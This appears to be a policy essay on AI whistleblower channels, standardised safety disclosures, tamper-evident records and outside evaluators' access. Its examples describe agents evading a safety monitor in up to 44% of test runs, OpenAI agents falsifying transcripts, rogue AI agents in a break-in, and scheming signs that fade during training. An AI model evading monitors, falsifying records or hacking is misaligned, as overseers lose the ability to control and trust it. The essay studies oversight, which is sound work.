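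The attached file may still identify the engineer, for example if the company puts a hidden mark in each person's copy. The three staff should therefore pass on the facts but not the original file. Contacting the company is even riskier. As in an internal investigation, a broad request is safer than one for a single test, and an official can send it to several companies at once. The AI Office already sends requests of this general kind. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal ones to 24 August 2026, three weeks after the office gained its enforcement powers.

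LawAI criticises California's external channels for having no anonymity or confidentiality requirements. This is slightly unfair to the hotline, since the Labor Code requires officials to keep a caller's identity confidential during their initial review. SB 53 also exempts employees' reports from public-records requests. But California has no inbox like the EU's for callers who want to stay anonymous, so a call may end before anyone with the right expertise has worked out what to ask.

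Some employees will want advice before they send anything. Beri and Baker suggest that an AI whistleblower office include a body that helps people judge whether they have reasonable cause to believe that a company has broken the rules. The AI Office advises on the process and on whether its tool is the right place for a report. Employees in California need such advice more, because SB 53's test for warnings about danger is hard to judge. The legislature could make the advice more valuable by treating employees as having reasonable cause if the office told them they did, provided they described the facts honestly.

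### Sorting 1,000 reports

Ziosi and colleagues count triage among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. An invented example shows how much depends on it. An office receives 1,000 reports in a year, of which 20 are serious. A quick first reading catches 90% of the serious reports and wrongly passes 10% of the rest, so the number of cases that go forward is

0.90 × 20 + 0.10 × 980 = 18 + 98 = 116.

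If each case takes 40 hours to check, the office needs 4,640 hours, or about three full-time investigators. Checking all 1,000 reports would take 25 investigators. The screen is clearly worth having, but 84% of the cases it passes are not serious, and it rejects two serious reports.

Adding fields to the reporting form for the model version, the number of runs and the location of the logs would help the first reader spot an empty complaint sooner and show the investigator where to start. Better staff, such as people who have tested models themselves, would also recognise a serious report that the sender has explained badly. The figures in the table are based on the assumption that either change halves the share of weak reports that get through.

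| | Serious reports passed | Other reports passed | Hours per case | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic screen | 18 | 98 | 40 | 4,640 |
| Better fields | 18 | 49 | 30 | 2,010 |
| Better staff, who catch 95% | 19 | 49 | 40 | 2,720 |

Under these assumptions, better form fields save the most time, and better staff find one additional serious report. Improving the fields is much cheaper, so an office should do that first and use some of the saved hours for hiring.

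An office can also catch more serious reports by screening less strictly. Suppose a looser screen catches 95% of the serious reports but passes 20% of the rest. The office then has 215 cases and 8,600 hours of work, so catching the one extra serious report takes another 3,960 hours, or about two and a half years of one person's work. That work is well worth doing if the report concerns a plan to use stolen model weights in an attack, but hard to justify if it concerns a safety framework that a company published a month late. The office should therefore set a low bar for allegations of imminent mass harm and a higher one for everything else.

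Someone should also look at every report within a day, if only to pick out the few urgent ones. Seven working days is a reasonable time for acknowledging most messages, but an attack could be over by then. California's choice of an emergency office makes some sense for this, since that office already runs a warning centre around the clock.

### Checking the facts, and passing cases on

To check the engineer's claim, an investigator would confirm that the test took place, count the failures in the logs, find out whether the company still uses that version of the monitor, and perhaps rerun the test. This takes technical skill and, unless the company cooperates, a legal right to see the logs.

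The EU has more of both than California. The European Commission says the AI Office employs more than 125 people in six units, but they include lawyers, economists and administrative assistants, and much of the office's work is promoting AI. The unit that evaluates frontier models had 36 staff when the enforcement powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Those 36 could easily find 4,640 hours for whistleblowers' reports if they didn't also have to supervise every provider of the most capable models. By October the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

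Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, write that California's government had barely any AI expertise, and that the Attorney General's office had announced it was hiring an AI expert. The emergency office has since recruited Michael Chen, who co-wrote the study by Ziosi and colleagues. These are sensible appointments, but the basic screen in the example above would occupy three investigators.

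Ganz and Koch also cite an AIWI survey of staff at frontier developers, in which every respondent had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. AIWI supports whistleblowers, so its respondents are probably more worried than their colleagues, and the true figure may be below 100%. Still, such doubt does keep people quiet. In at least 40% of Beri and Baker's cases, which cover people who did come forward, the whistleblower had to overcome a lack of trust that anyone would act. Telling whistleblowers what officials checked and decided would build more trust than telling them the case is "under review".

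Referral works best when another office is suited to handle the report. The AI Office can send reports about less powerful systems to national authorities, which have their own duties under the AI Act. California's Attorney General must refer hotline calls to the appropriate authority, but it is unclear which authority that would be when a call concerns a dangerous model that breaks no law. LawAI notes that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. A referral rule should at least require the first office to keep the case open until another office accepts it in writing, and to tell the sender which office accepted it.

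### Power to act on a report

An office that receives a report needs a separate legal power to change what a company does. LawAI's main criticism of SB 53 is that California has arranged for offices to receive reports without giving them enough power to act on them. The emergency office has no clear power to make companies change their behaviour, and the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene unless somebody has broken the law. If the engineer's company planned to run its agents with the faulty monitor, but had not lied about the monitor or departed from its own safety framework, both offices could know about the 12 failures and be unable to order a repair.

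If a company breaks the law, the state may not find out. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from an advocacy group, argues that the act provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on media reports, tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. In September 2026 a watchdog called the Midas Project supplied one such tip, alleging that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to, including on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). If the allegation is right, the Attorney General could seek a fine for OpenAI's failure to follow its own framework. Unlike a missing publication, a company's failure to file an incident report would not have been visible to an outside group like the Midas Project.

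The Hugging Face break-in tested the other half of LawAI's criticism. The state said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho's *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026). The Attorney General still sued OpenAI under other state laws, so his mandate may be somewhat wider than LawAI suggests, at least after an attack on another company. But he sued four months after the break-in, and those laws would be harder to use against a company whose agents had not yet harmed anyone.

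Ganz and Koch argue that SB 53 already lets the emergency office specify what companies' risk assessments must contain, so it could demand a count of failures in place of "most attempts". The law's text seems to offer little support for this. It requires the office to set up mechanisms for receiving reports and summaries, but leaves the companies to write them. An early version of the bill was stronger in this respect because it sent incident reports to the Attorney General, who could also make rules. Amendments later moved the reports to the emergency office and removed the rule-making power, as two California State Assembly analyses show.

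California's government has since accepted that the law is too weak. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up new safety plans, reviving parts of a tougher bill he had vetoed two years earlier (LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026)). Under the resulting recommendations, released on 18 November, the state would set baseline safety standards, widen incident reporting, require independent testing throughout training and deployment, and be able to order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

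None of this is law yet, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so the legislature and his successor will decide. The shutdown power addresses LawAI's criticism for the worst cases, but it is too drastic a response to a monitor that misses a quarter of forbidden actions in a test. For most reports, California would get more use from smaller powers to demand the logs and to order a company to fix a specific fault by a set date.

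The EU has powers of increasing severity and has started to use the mildest. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their recent incidents, including how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). In an open letter to EU leaders, three civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urge the Commission to be ready to follow such questions with evaluations, fines and removal from the market. They also point out that the most demanding duties rest on what the companies declare about themselves, and ask for enough staff to verify it. Reports from insiders could contradict some of these declarations.

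### Floods, false reports, leaks and politics

The usual objection to accepting reports freely is that too many weak ones will arrive. If the office in the example above received 4,000 more reports, none of them serious, the basic screen would pass 516 cases and the work would rise from 4,640 to 20,640 hours, enough for 13 investigators. This worry is realistic. Beri and Baker cite complaints that the SEC has only 30 to 50 people to sift tens of thousands of tips a year, and AI has made long, plausible reports very easy to write. With the better fields, however, the same 5,000 reports would take 8,010 hours.

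The EU also limits the volume of reports by giving different groups separate channels. Only people with a professional link to a provider may use the anonymous tool. Others can use a complaints form, but they must identify themselves and describe the alleged breach in detail, according to the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* page. California's portal accepts reports of critical safety incidents from any member of the public, so it is at greater risk of receiving more reports than it can handle. It should at least keep a separate queue for developers and their staff.

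Malicious reports are a smaller problem in number but could do more damage. A rival might invent a scandal, or a dismissed employee might exaggerate one. Beri and Baker argue that the number of false reports matters less than how often they succeed, because a company that expects punishment either way has less reason to obey the law. Suppose the fine is $1 million, and a company has a 30% chance of paying it if it breaks the rules and a 5% chance if it does not. Obeying saves the company

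(0.30 − 0.05) × $1,000,000 = $250,000

on average. If the office becomes gullible and the 5% rises to 20%, obeying saves only $100,000.

As a safeguard, officials should let a report justify opening an inquiry but never treat it as proof. They should find independent evidence, hear the company's answer before imposing a penalty, and refer knowingly false reports for prosecution. They should not dismiss a report because the sender is angry, since at least a third of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample, all of whom made successful reports, seem to have held a grudge.

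Companies also fear that the government will leak their secrets, and an office that holds records of every frontier developer's unrepaired weaknesses would be an obvious target for spies. California's emergency office must leave trade secrets and details that would endanger cybersecurity or national security out of its annual report (Counsel Stack). This rule and the exemption from public-records requests prevent lawful disclosure but don't protect against theft. Collecting less information is a better protection, and an official can do this by inspecting the most sensitive material at the company and taking away only counts and dates. The office should also record every time someone opens a file, so that it can trace a leak.

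If reports are confidential, the public can't see whether the office ignores them. This matters most when politics could influence the office. In November, the governor proposed new rules and attacked President Trump's AI policy in the same announcement, and California's Attorney General is an elected politician. A company could reasonably worry that officials would use its confidential reports against it in a campaign. Employees worry instead that officials will suppress a report about a company that donates to them or employs many voters. Permanent civil servants should therefore triage reports by published criteria and record why they close each case. An auditor who answers to the legislature could read a random sample of closed cases every year. A company should also be able to challenge a shutdown order in court within days, but the order should stay in force meanwhile if lives are at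 risk.

### One office or several

If a company tells the authorities that its monitor "caught most attempts" and an engineer tells them that it missed 12 of 50, an official who sees both messages will notice the problem at once. In California, however, the company's message would probably go to the emergency office and the engineer's to the Attorney General. The act lets the two offices share reports but does not require them to, so it is possible that nobody will compare the messages.

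Having several offices also confuses the people meant to use them. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* finds it unclear which federal agencies may receive a protected report, and whether a member of Congress counts. A third state body, the Department of Technology, reviews the act's definitions and directs anyone reporting an incident to the emergency office's portal (California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*). Hiring is also difficult because few people can judge a monitor test, and a state that needs three such people should not spread them across three agencies.

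A good argument for having more than one office is that a single office can fail completely, through capture, laziness or political pressure, leaving a serious report with nowhere else to go. When FAA managers sided with Boeing against their own engineers, a second regulator with the same file might have objected. Separate offices also suit different tasks, since an emergency service is used to acting within hours and a prosecutor to building a case over months.

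The EU's arrangement has most of the benefits of both. Besides the whistleblower tool and the complaints form, it has a channel for companies that build products on someone else's model to complain about missing documentation or poor incident reporting (CADE's *European Commission introduces new channels for reporting AI Act violations*). All three lead to the AI Office, which can put the reports together. However, no second body automatically receives copies of the serious ones. Illinois comes closer by requiring developers' incident reports to go to two offices at once, though the rule does not cover reports from employees. A combined design would have several reporting channels, one technical team, and automatic copies of serious reports to a prosecutor who does not work for that team's managers. Each extra copy slightly raises the risk of a leak, so the prosecutor should receive the sender's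 identity only with the sender's consent.

SB 53 allows California's Office of Emergency Services to accept a federal reporting rule instead of its own if the federal rule is at least roughly as strict, even if it doesn't require developers to send reports to California. If Congress passes such a rule and the office accepts it, developers could stop using the state's portal. Before accepting a federal rule, the office should get a firm agreement that the federal government will forward the reports.

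## Standard formats for safety disclosures

An official can compare a company's report with an engineer's warning only if the company and the engineer measured the same thing. A standard disclosure format has fixed fields and rules that are meant to make such comparisons possible.

### How a fixed format limits selection

Required fields in a disclosure form make missing evidence visible. Google DeepMind's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's scores on chemistry and biology tests only with those of earlier Gemini models. Readers could see that the model had improved, but not how it compared with a specialist. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) added published scores for human experts. Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the others. If a form had required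 expert scores, Google DeepMind would have had to supply them or leave the field blank.

Common definitions make results comparable. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio designed a test in which models troubleshoot virology experiments. OpenAI used a version with one correct answer per question and reported that its model o3 scored 59%, the same as its predecessor o1. SecureBio later tested both models on a harder version, which required them to pick every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. The easier version had hidden a real improvement. OpenAI had disclosed which version it used, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommended method, but few readers would have guessed how much the choice mattered.

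If software copies the model version, the number of runs and the number of failures directly from the testing system into the record, there is less to edit, and nobody can change "12 failures" to "a few". Staff still decide which tests to connect and what the results mean. The software will also copy mistakes, such as a logging fault that counts some failures twice, so the company should be able to attach a correction but not delete the original entry.

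### Published reports, confidential filings and direct feeds

A published report has to leave out dangerous details and trade secrets, but anyone can check it against their own experience of the model. A confidential filing can include those details and secrets, though only a few officials will read it. A disclosure interface sends records from the company's software to the authority's in a fixed, machine-readable format. Officials can then search thousands of records for missing numbers or sudden changes, but the format is poorly suited to an argument about why a risk is acceptable.

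A company could produce all three from one record, with each field marked as public or confidential. This would make it harder to report a lower failure rate to the public than to the authority, because both figures would come from the same field.

### Five versions of one test

Suppose the researcher who found 12 misses in 50 runs tries five methods of hiding a forbidden action from the monitor, with 100 runs of each. The agent succeeds in 12%, 15%, 18%, 31% and 44% of runs. In a free-form report, the company could truthfully write any of these sentences:

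- "The agent evaded the monitor in 12% of test runs using a known method."
- "In most versions of the test, the monitor caught more than 80% of attempts."
- "On average, the monitor caught 76% of attempts."

None of them reveals the 44%, which matters most because an agent that discovers the best method can keep using it. If each attempt is independent and nobody intervenes after a failure, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds is

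1 − (1 − 0.44)³ ≈ 0.82.

With the 12% method, the chance is only 0.32.

A format that requires researchers to report every run would also show how many methods they tried. Readers need that number to interpret a best or worst result. If five methods each had a true success rate of 24%, luck alone would put the lowest result at about 19% on average and the highest at about 29%. With 20 such methods, the lowest would average about 16%. A company could therefore make a monitor look better by running more versions of a test and reporting only the most favourable one.

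The 44% rate is too high to be explained by this kind of luck. Its 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well, is 35% to 54%. The company should still repeat the strongest method with fresh runs, because the highest of several results tends to overstate the true rate.

The raw logs could reveal another problem. Suppose that in 40 of the 100 runs with the 12% method, the agent refused to attempt the forbidden action at all. It then succeeded in 12 of 60 real attempts, or 20%. The resulting record might look like this:

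| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Record number | 417 (previous record: 416) |
| Question tested | Can the agent complete a forbidden action without the monitor flagging it? |
| Agent version | Snapshot of 3 November, the same as the planned internal release |
| Safeguards active | Monitor version 2.1; agent trained to refuse harmful requests |
| Runs started and reported | 500 started, 500 reported; five methods with 100 runs each |
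| Successful evasions | A: 12; B: 15; C: 18; D: 31; E: 44 |
| Refusals | A: 40; none for B to E |
| Strongest method | E, with 44% success (95% interval: 35% to 54%) |
| Threshold set before testing | Above 5%, the monitor is not adequate on its own (set 20 October) |
| First seen | 5 November, by the tester |
| Disagreements | The team lead considers method E unrealistic; the tester does not |
| Withheld from the public version | How method E works; the authority has the details |
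| Raw logs | Complete; kept for five years; fingerprint published 6 November |
| Record lapses if | The company changes the agent or the monitor |

The team lead may be right about method E, but the company now has to justify that view to a reader who can see the result.

### What the existing formats require

No existing format requires this whole record. The table shows who uses each of the main formats and whether it would require the 44% figure to be reported.

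| Format | Who fills it in | Who reads it | Would the 44% have to appear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU model report | Developers that signed the Code of Practice | AI Office; sometimes the public, in summary | Probably, if the company treats the five methods as different test settings |
| SB 53 transparency report | Frontier developers | The public | No; a summary of results is enough |
| STREAM | Developers, voluntarily | The public; reviewers who grade reports | Probably, but the first version covers only chemical and biological tests |
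| FLARE-AI flaw report | Outside researchers and users | Developers, security bodies and incident databases | Only if the person reporting knows it |
| OECD incident framework | Anyone with knowledge of an incident | Governments and the public | No; it has no field for a failure rate |

Developers that signed the EU Code must send the AI Office a model report before placing a model on the market. The report describes the model and how the company assessed and reduced its risks, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). For each evaluation, the company must describe the tasks, the scoring and the methods it used to draw out the model's abilities. It must also compare scores across model versions and test settings, and with human scores where applicable.

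The company must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These samples are a useful but small check. If the company counted each method as a separate evaluation, five random samples would include no successful evasion about 53% of the time for method A and 6% of the time for method E. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and an official who saw method E's 44% evasion rate would have good reason to do so.

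Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code, the detail in reports should be proportionate to the risk, which gives companies some room to argue for less. The chapter also requires companies to log changes to their safety frameworks, with reasons. This should help with a problem identified by Stelling and colleagues, who found that some companies had weakened their published commitments without a clear explanation and that readers could not easily tell a sensible revision from a retreat. The Commission added a template for serious incidents in November 2025, according to MLex (2025). Because the full model reports are confidential, outsiders cannot study how well companies complete them.

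California requires public disclosure but in less detail. SB 53, which AGORA reproduces, requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report must contain the developer's website and contact method, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, how much outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under their safety frameworks.

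The act's opening findings call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but most of the standardised fields, such as the developer's website, have little to do with danger. The most important fields are summaries, and the act doesn't specify how many runs or which results they must include. A developer needs no transparency report for a model it uses only internally, so the monitor result might appear only in the confidential summaries that large developers send to the emergency office.

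STREAM, a voluntary standard, is much more precise. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, developed it with advice from 23 experts in government, companies, universities and civil society. It has 28 criteria in six groups:

- **The threat:** which danger the test concerns, what score would indicate it, and an example question with an answer.
- **The test:** the number and type of questions, who wrote the answer key, and how people or software graded the answers.
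- **Drawing out the model's abilities:** the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, and the prompts, tools and computing time the testers used.
- **Performance:** suitable summary scores, the uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under major alternative conditions.
- **Comparison:** how human experts scored and how the testers recruited them, or why human scores would not be useful.
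- **Interpretation:** the conclusion about risk, what evidence would overturn it, predictions for future models, the time allowed for review before release, and any notable disagreements.

Each criterion has a minimum version worth half a point and a full version worth one point. For example, a company earns half a point for giving a confidence interval and a full point if it also gives the number of runs. McCaslin and colleagues expect the average and maximum scores to be the most informative in most cases, because a single dangerous answer can matter more than a good average. But they let companies choose their summary statistics if they explain the choice. A company that reported only the 24% average from the monitor test would therefore have some defence, unless the five methods counted as major alternative conditions.

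Reed and colleagues used STREAM to grade the reports on o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Some criteria are alternatives to each other, so at most 23 apply to any one test. Eight of the 23 were fully met by at least one report for some test, and another eight were met only partly. No report met the other seven, which included giving an example question, fully describing how testers drew out the model's abilities, and stating what would prove the conclusion wrong. On the test each report covered best, Gemini's report at least partly met 5 of 19 applicable criteria, o3's 11 of 20 and Claude's 11 of 23.

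All three graders had helped write STREAM, although they invited the companies to dispute the scores. The reports came out in spring 2025, before the standard existed, so the study provides a baseline but doesn't show whether STREAM changed anything. It probably makes the industry's reporting at that time look better than it was, because the graders chose three of the most detailed reports available.

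### Reports from outsiders

Companies' disclosure formats do not cover problems that users and independent researchers find. In 2025 Shayne Longpre and co-authors proposed a standard report for these flaws, with fields including the system version, when the problem occurred, a description and the policy it violates. They define a flaw as any condition or behaviour that allows a model to violate a policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects, whether or not anyone has been harmed.

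Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) turned this idea into a working form in *FLARE-AI*. They first compared 12 existing reporting systems, which ranged from 7 fields on one OpenAI form to 53 on a form from the security organisation MITRE. Only three allowed anonymous reports. Most had a field for the model's name but not for details such as its version or how the person had accessed it, which developers need to reproduce a fault. Someone who found a flaw affecting several companies' models had to fill in a different form for each company.

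FLARE-AI has six required fields and up to 30 in total. Reporters first state whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it deliberately and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Their answers determine which further questions appear. The software then produces a machine-readable report, which reporters can keep or send to several developers, security bodies and databases at once. Sending it to all of them together saves work and alerts companies that would otherwise depend on a competitor to warn them. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads people to report more flaws or companies to fix them faster. They describe it as a coordination tool, so a developer cannot use it to meet its legal duties to the EU AI Office.

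The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, designed its reporting format so that incidents could be compared across borders. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) reduces 88 possible criteria to 29, of which seven are mandatory: a title, a description, how the AI system was involved, who is reporting, supporting material, the severity and the type of harm. Reporters choose many of the answers from fixed lists. The severity list runs from "hazard" to "disaster", so the format can record a danger that has not yet hurt anyone.

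In the framework, the system's name and version, the developer, the date and the steps to reproduce the incident are optional. This is reasonable for a bystander who doesn't know them, but a developer always knows the name and version of its own model. Perset and colleagues allow authorities to make more fields mandatory, and any authority that uses the framework for companies should do so. After the framework was published, JD Supra's *AI Watch* noted that it was unclear whether governments would adopt it. The OECD's own incident monitor now has a form with 29 fields, the same number as the framework, and seven of the form's fields are required.

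### Proving that nobody changed a record

A company could complete a record honestly and then alter it after an accident. A cryptographic commitment lets others detect the change without seeing the record in advance. It relies on a hash function, a calculation that turns a file of any size into a short string of characters called a fingerprint. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and changing a single digit in the file gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, it is not feasible to find two files with the same fingerprint.

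For the monitor record, the procedure would be:

1. The company generates a long random number r and joins it to the record m.
2. It calculates the fingerprint c = H(r, m), where H is the hash function.
3. It sends c to the authority or a public register, which adds the date. The record itself stays secret.
4. If an inspector later needs the record, the company hands over r and m. The inspector repeats the calculation and checks that the result is c.

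If someone has changed "44" to "14" in the meantime, the fingerprints will not match. The random number prevents outsiders from guessing the failure rate. Without it, an outsider who knew the rest of the record's wording could calculate a fingerprint for each of the 101 possible whole percentages and see which one matched.

This proves that the record existed on that date and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the record was true. For example, a fingerprint of the transcripts that OpenAI's agents falsified would have shown only that the false version was unchanged.

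A fingerprint also cannot prove that the company recorded everything. If the researcher ran method E on a separate computer and never entered the results, the fingerprints of the other four would still match. A company could instead register two versions of a record, one with method E and one without, and later reveal only the one it preferred.

Numbered records and a rule that the company must open every commitment on request would prevent the second trick. The first is harder to stop. The testing system could register each run when it starts, so that inspectors can see which runs have no result. An inspector could also compare the registered runs with the company's records of computer use. If the agent used enough computing time for 500 runs and the company registered only 400, the company would have to explain the difference. This would work better for large, expensive tests than for small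 ones, whose computer use could be hard to distinguish from the company's other work.

### What drug trials show

Medicine has dealt with selective reporting for much longer than AI has. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues compared the trial results that companies had filed with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for 12 antidepressants with those published in medical journals. The FDA judged 38 of the 74 trials positive, and journals published 37 of those. Of the other 36 trials, 22 never appeared in a journal and 11 appeared in a form that made the results look positive. A doctor who read only the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, while the FDA judged 51% positive.

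The researchers could discover this because companies had to register their trials with the FDA and file the results, including bad ones. But these confidential filings did not prevent misleading reporting in the journals. An AI authority with a complete record of the monitor tests would likewise have to compare it with what the company published.

Declaring the plan in public before the trial seems to help more. In a 2015 paper, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined large, publicly funded American trials of heart disease treatments. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit. After 2000, when researchers had begun declaring their main measure of success in a public registry, only 2 of 25 did. Ordinary treatment had also improved by then, making it harder for a new treatment to do better, so registration may not explain the whole drop. But researchers who name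 their main measure in advance can't easily switch to whichever one gives the best result.

Checklists have had a weaker effect. The best known is CONSORT, which lists what a report on a randomised trial should contain. A 2012 review for the research network Cochrane found that journals endorsing CONSORT did better on 25 of 27 measures of complete reporting, but the difference was statistically significant for only five. Many journals endorsed the checklist without enforcing it. Legal duties can also go unenforced. Nicholas DeVito and colleagues found in 2020 that only 41% of trials covered by a US reporting law had results posted within the one-year deadline, and regulators had not fined anyone for missing it.

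This evidence suggests that registering important AI tests in advance, and having someone check the entries, would work better than only publishing a better template. But an AI developer may run thousands of small tests a week, whereas a drug company runs a limited number of trials, so a rule that covered every AI test would fill the register with unimportant entries. The rule could instead cover tests that inform a decision to release a model or use it internally. Registration could be automatic, so that researchers do not have to fill in a form before trying an idea.

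### Boilerplate and tests that suit the form

Companies can fill in every field of a standard form and still tell the reader very little. Travis Dyer, Mark Lang and Lorien Stice-Lawrence found that the median annual report of an American public company grew from about 23,000 words in 1996 to nearly 50,000 in 2013. The reports also became more repetitive and less specific, and new disclosure rules accounted for most of the extra length. An AI developer's lawyers could easily write a paragraph on "limitations" general enough to reuse for every model.

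Numbers, dates and choices from a list are harder to pad than free text. McCaslin and colleagues therefore preferred specific questions, such as whether someone independent had reviewed a test's answer key, to vague ones, such as how the company developed the test. An authority could also compare each free-text entry with the company's previous report and ask about any that had not changed.

A worse problem is that a company may choose tests because they look good on the form. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognise the official emissions test and pollute less while it was running. An AI developer could cheat less openly, by relying on an easy multiple-choice test that produces tidy scores and skipping a long trial with an agent whose results are hard to summarise. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a report can satisfy STREAM even if the tests it describes are badly flawed,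 and they warn against using a score to judge whether a model is safe. The authority could limit this by specifying a few tests itself and changing some of them every year without notice.

### Dangerous detail and forms that age

The public version of a record has to omit some details, such as how method E works. STREAM lets a company withhold such details from the public if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publishes that body's statement about them. An example question can appear with its dangerous parts blacked out, as long as readers can still judge how difficult it is. The outside body needs enough access, including to raw logs, to check what it attests to.

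A few kinds of evidence should not be submitted even through a confidential form. Possessing child sexual abuse material can be a crime even for someone who wants to report it, so FLARE-AI directs users to the appropriate authorities instead of accepting the report. FLARE-AI keeps no copies of other reports, to avoid creating another target for attackers, but each recipient still has to protect the reports it receives.

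Formats also go out of date quickly. The first version of STREAM suits tests where a model answers questions, while much of the danger now comes from agents that act for hours. No form written in 2025 would have had a field for agents leaving notes for one another on a software server. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety chapter suggested regular reviews, perhaps every two years, with emergency changes only in very rare cases. Two years is a long time in this field, but monthly changes to a form would make it impossible to compare one year's disclosures with the next.

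A compromise would be to keep a few core fields fixed, such as the model version, the runs, the failures, the dates and the location of the logs. The authority could revise separate annexes for biology, cyberattacks and agents as often as needed. The form should also have a compulsory free-text field for any other evidence of danger, and a named person should have to sign that field. Someone who saw agents exchange notes but left the field blank would then have signed a false statement.

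Individual records can expire even sooner than the form. Brundage and colleagues point out that an accurate conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want audit findings to lapse automatically when their assumptions no longer hold. The monitor record therefore lists the changes that would invalidate it. If the company replaced monitor 2.1, it could no longer cite the old results, good or bad, as evidence about the new monitor.

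## Outside evaluators' access and freedom to report

Someone outside the company has to check whether a standard safety record is true. For AI models, specialist organisations such as METR and Redwood Research do most of this work, usually with access given at the developer's invitation. The developer picks the evaluator, decides what it may examine and can choose not to invite it back. It can therefore hold back an evaluator's findings as easily as an employee's, and sometimes more easily. An evaluator may never learn that the test with 12 misses in 50 runs exists, whereas an engineer who works on the monitor will at least hear about it.

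Evaluators have some advantages over employees. They hold no shares that the developer can cancel, and their reputation depends on being candid. But only a few companies train frontier models, so an evaluator that loses one company's trust loses much of what it could study. Brundage and colleagues observe that when developers share non-public information, they usually do so under individual contracts that the public rarely sees, and that they can strongly influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication.

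### The contract terms that matter

The table lists the terms that determine what an evaluator can find and report. The last column is based largely on recommendations by Charnock and colleagues.

| Term | How it can hold evidence back | A better version |
|---|---|---|
| Access to models, logs and staff | The evaluator can only send questions to a finished model | The same access as employees who do similar work, with reasons for any refusal |
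| Scope | The company leaves out the system most likely to fail | The evaluator can pursue unexpected findings |
| Notes | Company lawyers decide which notes the evaluator keeps | Limits on sensitive details leaving the building, but not on conclusions |
| Review before publication | The company removes or delays bad results | A short period to correct errors, and narrow redactions that the report discloses |
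| Telling an authority | The confidentiality agreement has no exception for governments | A written exception, with an agreed threshold for using it |
| Termination | The company ends the work when results look bad | The evaluator can still report what it has already found |

During three weeks at Anthropic, a METR evaluator found two monitoring flaws that someone who could only send prompts to the model over the internet would probably have missed. In the first, changing a single setting made an agent's activity look as if it came from a different program, so the company's monitoring ignored it. METR described this flaw as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems. The second was a bug that left subagents (helpers that an agent starts for itself) unmonitored. Anthropic fixed that bug within a day.

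Access to earlier versions of a model can also matter. During one stage of training OpenAI's o3, the share of cases in which the model mentioned that it might be in a test rose from 2% to over 20%. Charnock and colleagues also cite evidence that signs of scheming can grow during training and then disappear, because the model stops writing down its reasoning or learns to phrase it innocently. An evaluator who receives only the final version could then find nothing wrong.

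Developers' control over what outside evaluators publish varies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information for a wider report on frontier risks and let METR publish the report without their approval, but it left out some supporting context without marking each omission. For the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI kept a much broader right to redact.

### What a favourable report is worth

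Control over scope and termination can make a favourable report almost worthless even if every sentence in it is true. Suppose that 30% of developers have a serious flaw in their monitoring. A good evaluation finds the flaw 80% of the time, and wrongly reports one at 5% of the sound companies. If evaluators publish every result, the chance that a company with a favourable report has the flaw is

(0.30 × 0.20) ÷ (0.30 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.95) ≈ 0.08.

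If a company can withhold an unfavourable report and hire a second evaluator without disclosing it, and the two evaluators' results are independent, 13% of companies that end up with a favourable report have the flaw. Narrowing the scope makes a favourable report even less informative. If the company instead excludes the systems where the flaw is easiest to see, and the chance of finding it falls from 80% to 20%, then 27% of companies with a favourable report have the flaw, compared with the 30% a reader would have guessed without seeing a report.

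Charnock and colleagues discuss a compromise for developers who insist on being able to block a report, in which the evaluator would still publish the purpose and dates of the assessment. In the example, if companies block all unfavourable reports and no others, there is an 87% chance that a company that blocks one has the flaw. Silence would then be almost as damaging as the report, so blocking it would gain the company little. In practice, some companies would block a report to protect a genuine secret, which would make silence harder to interpret. Charnock and colleagues prefer a guarantee that developers cannot block findings. If the developer limits the scope of the assessment, neither rule helps unless the evaluator also publishes what it was not allowed to examine.

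### Compliance reviews, audits and embedded assessments

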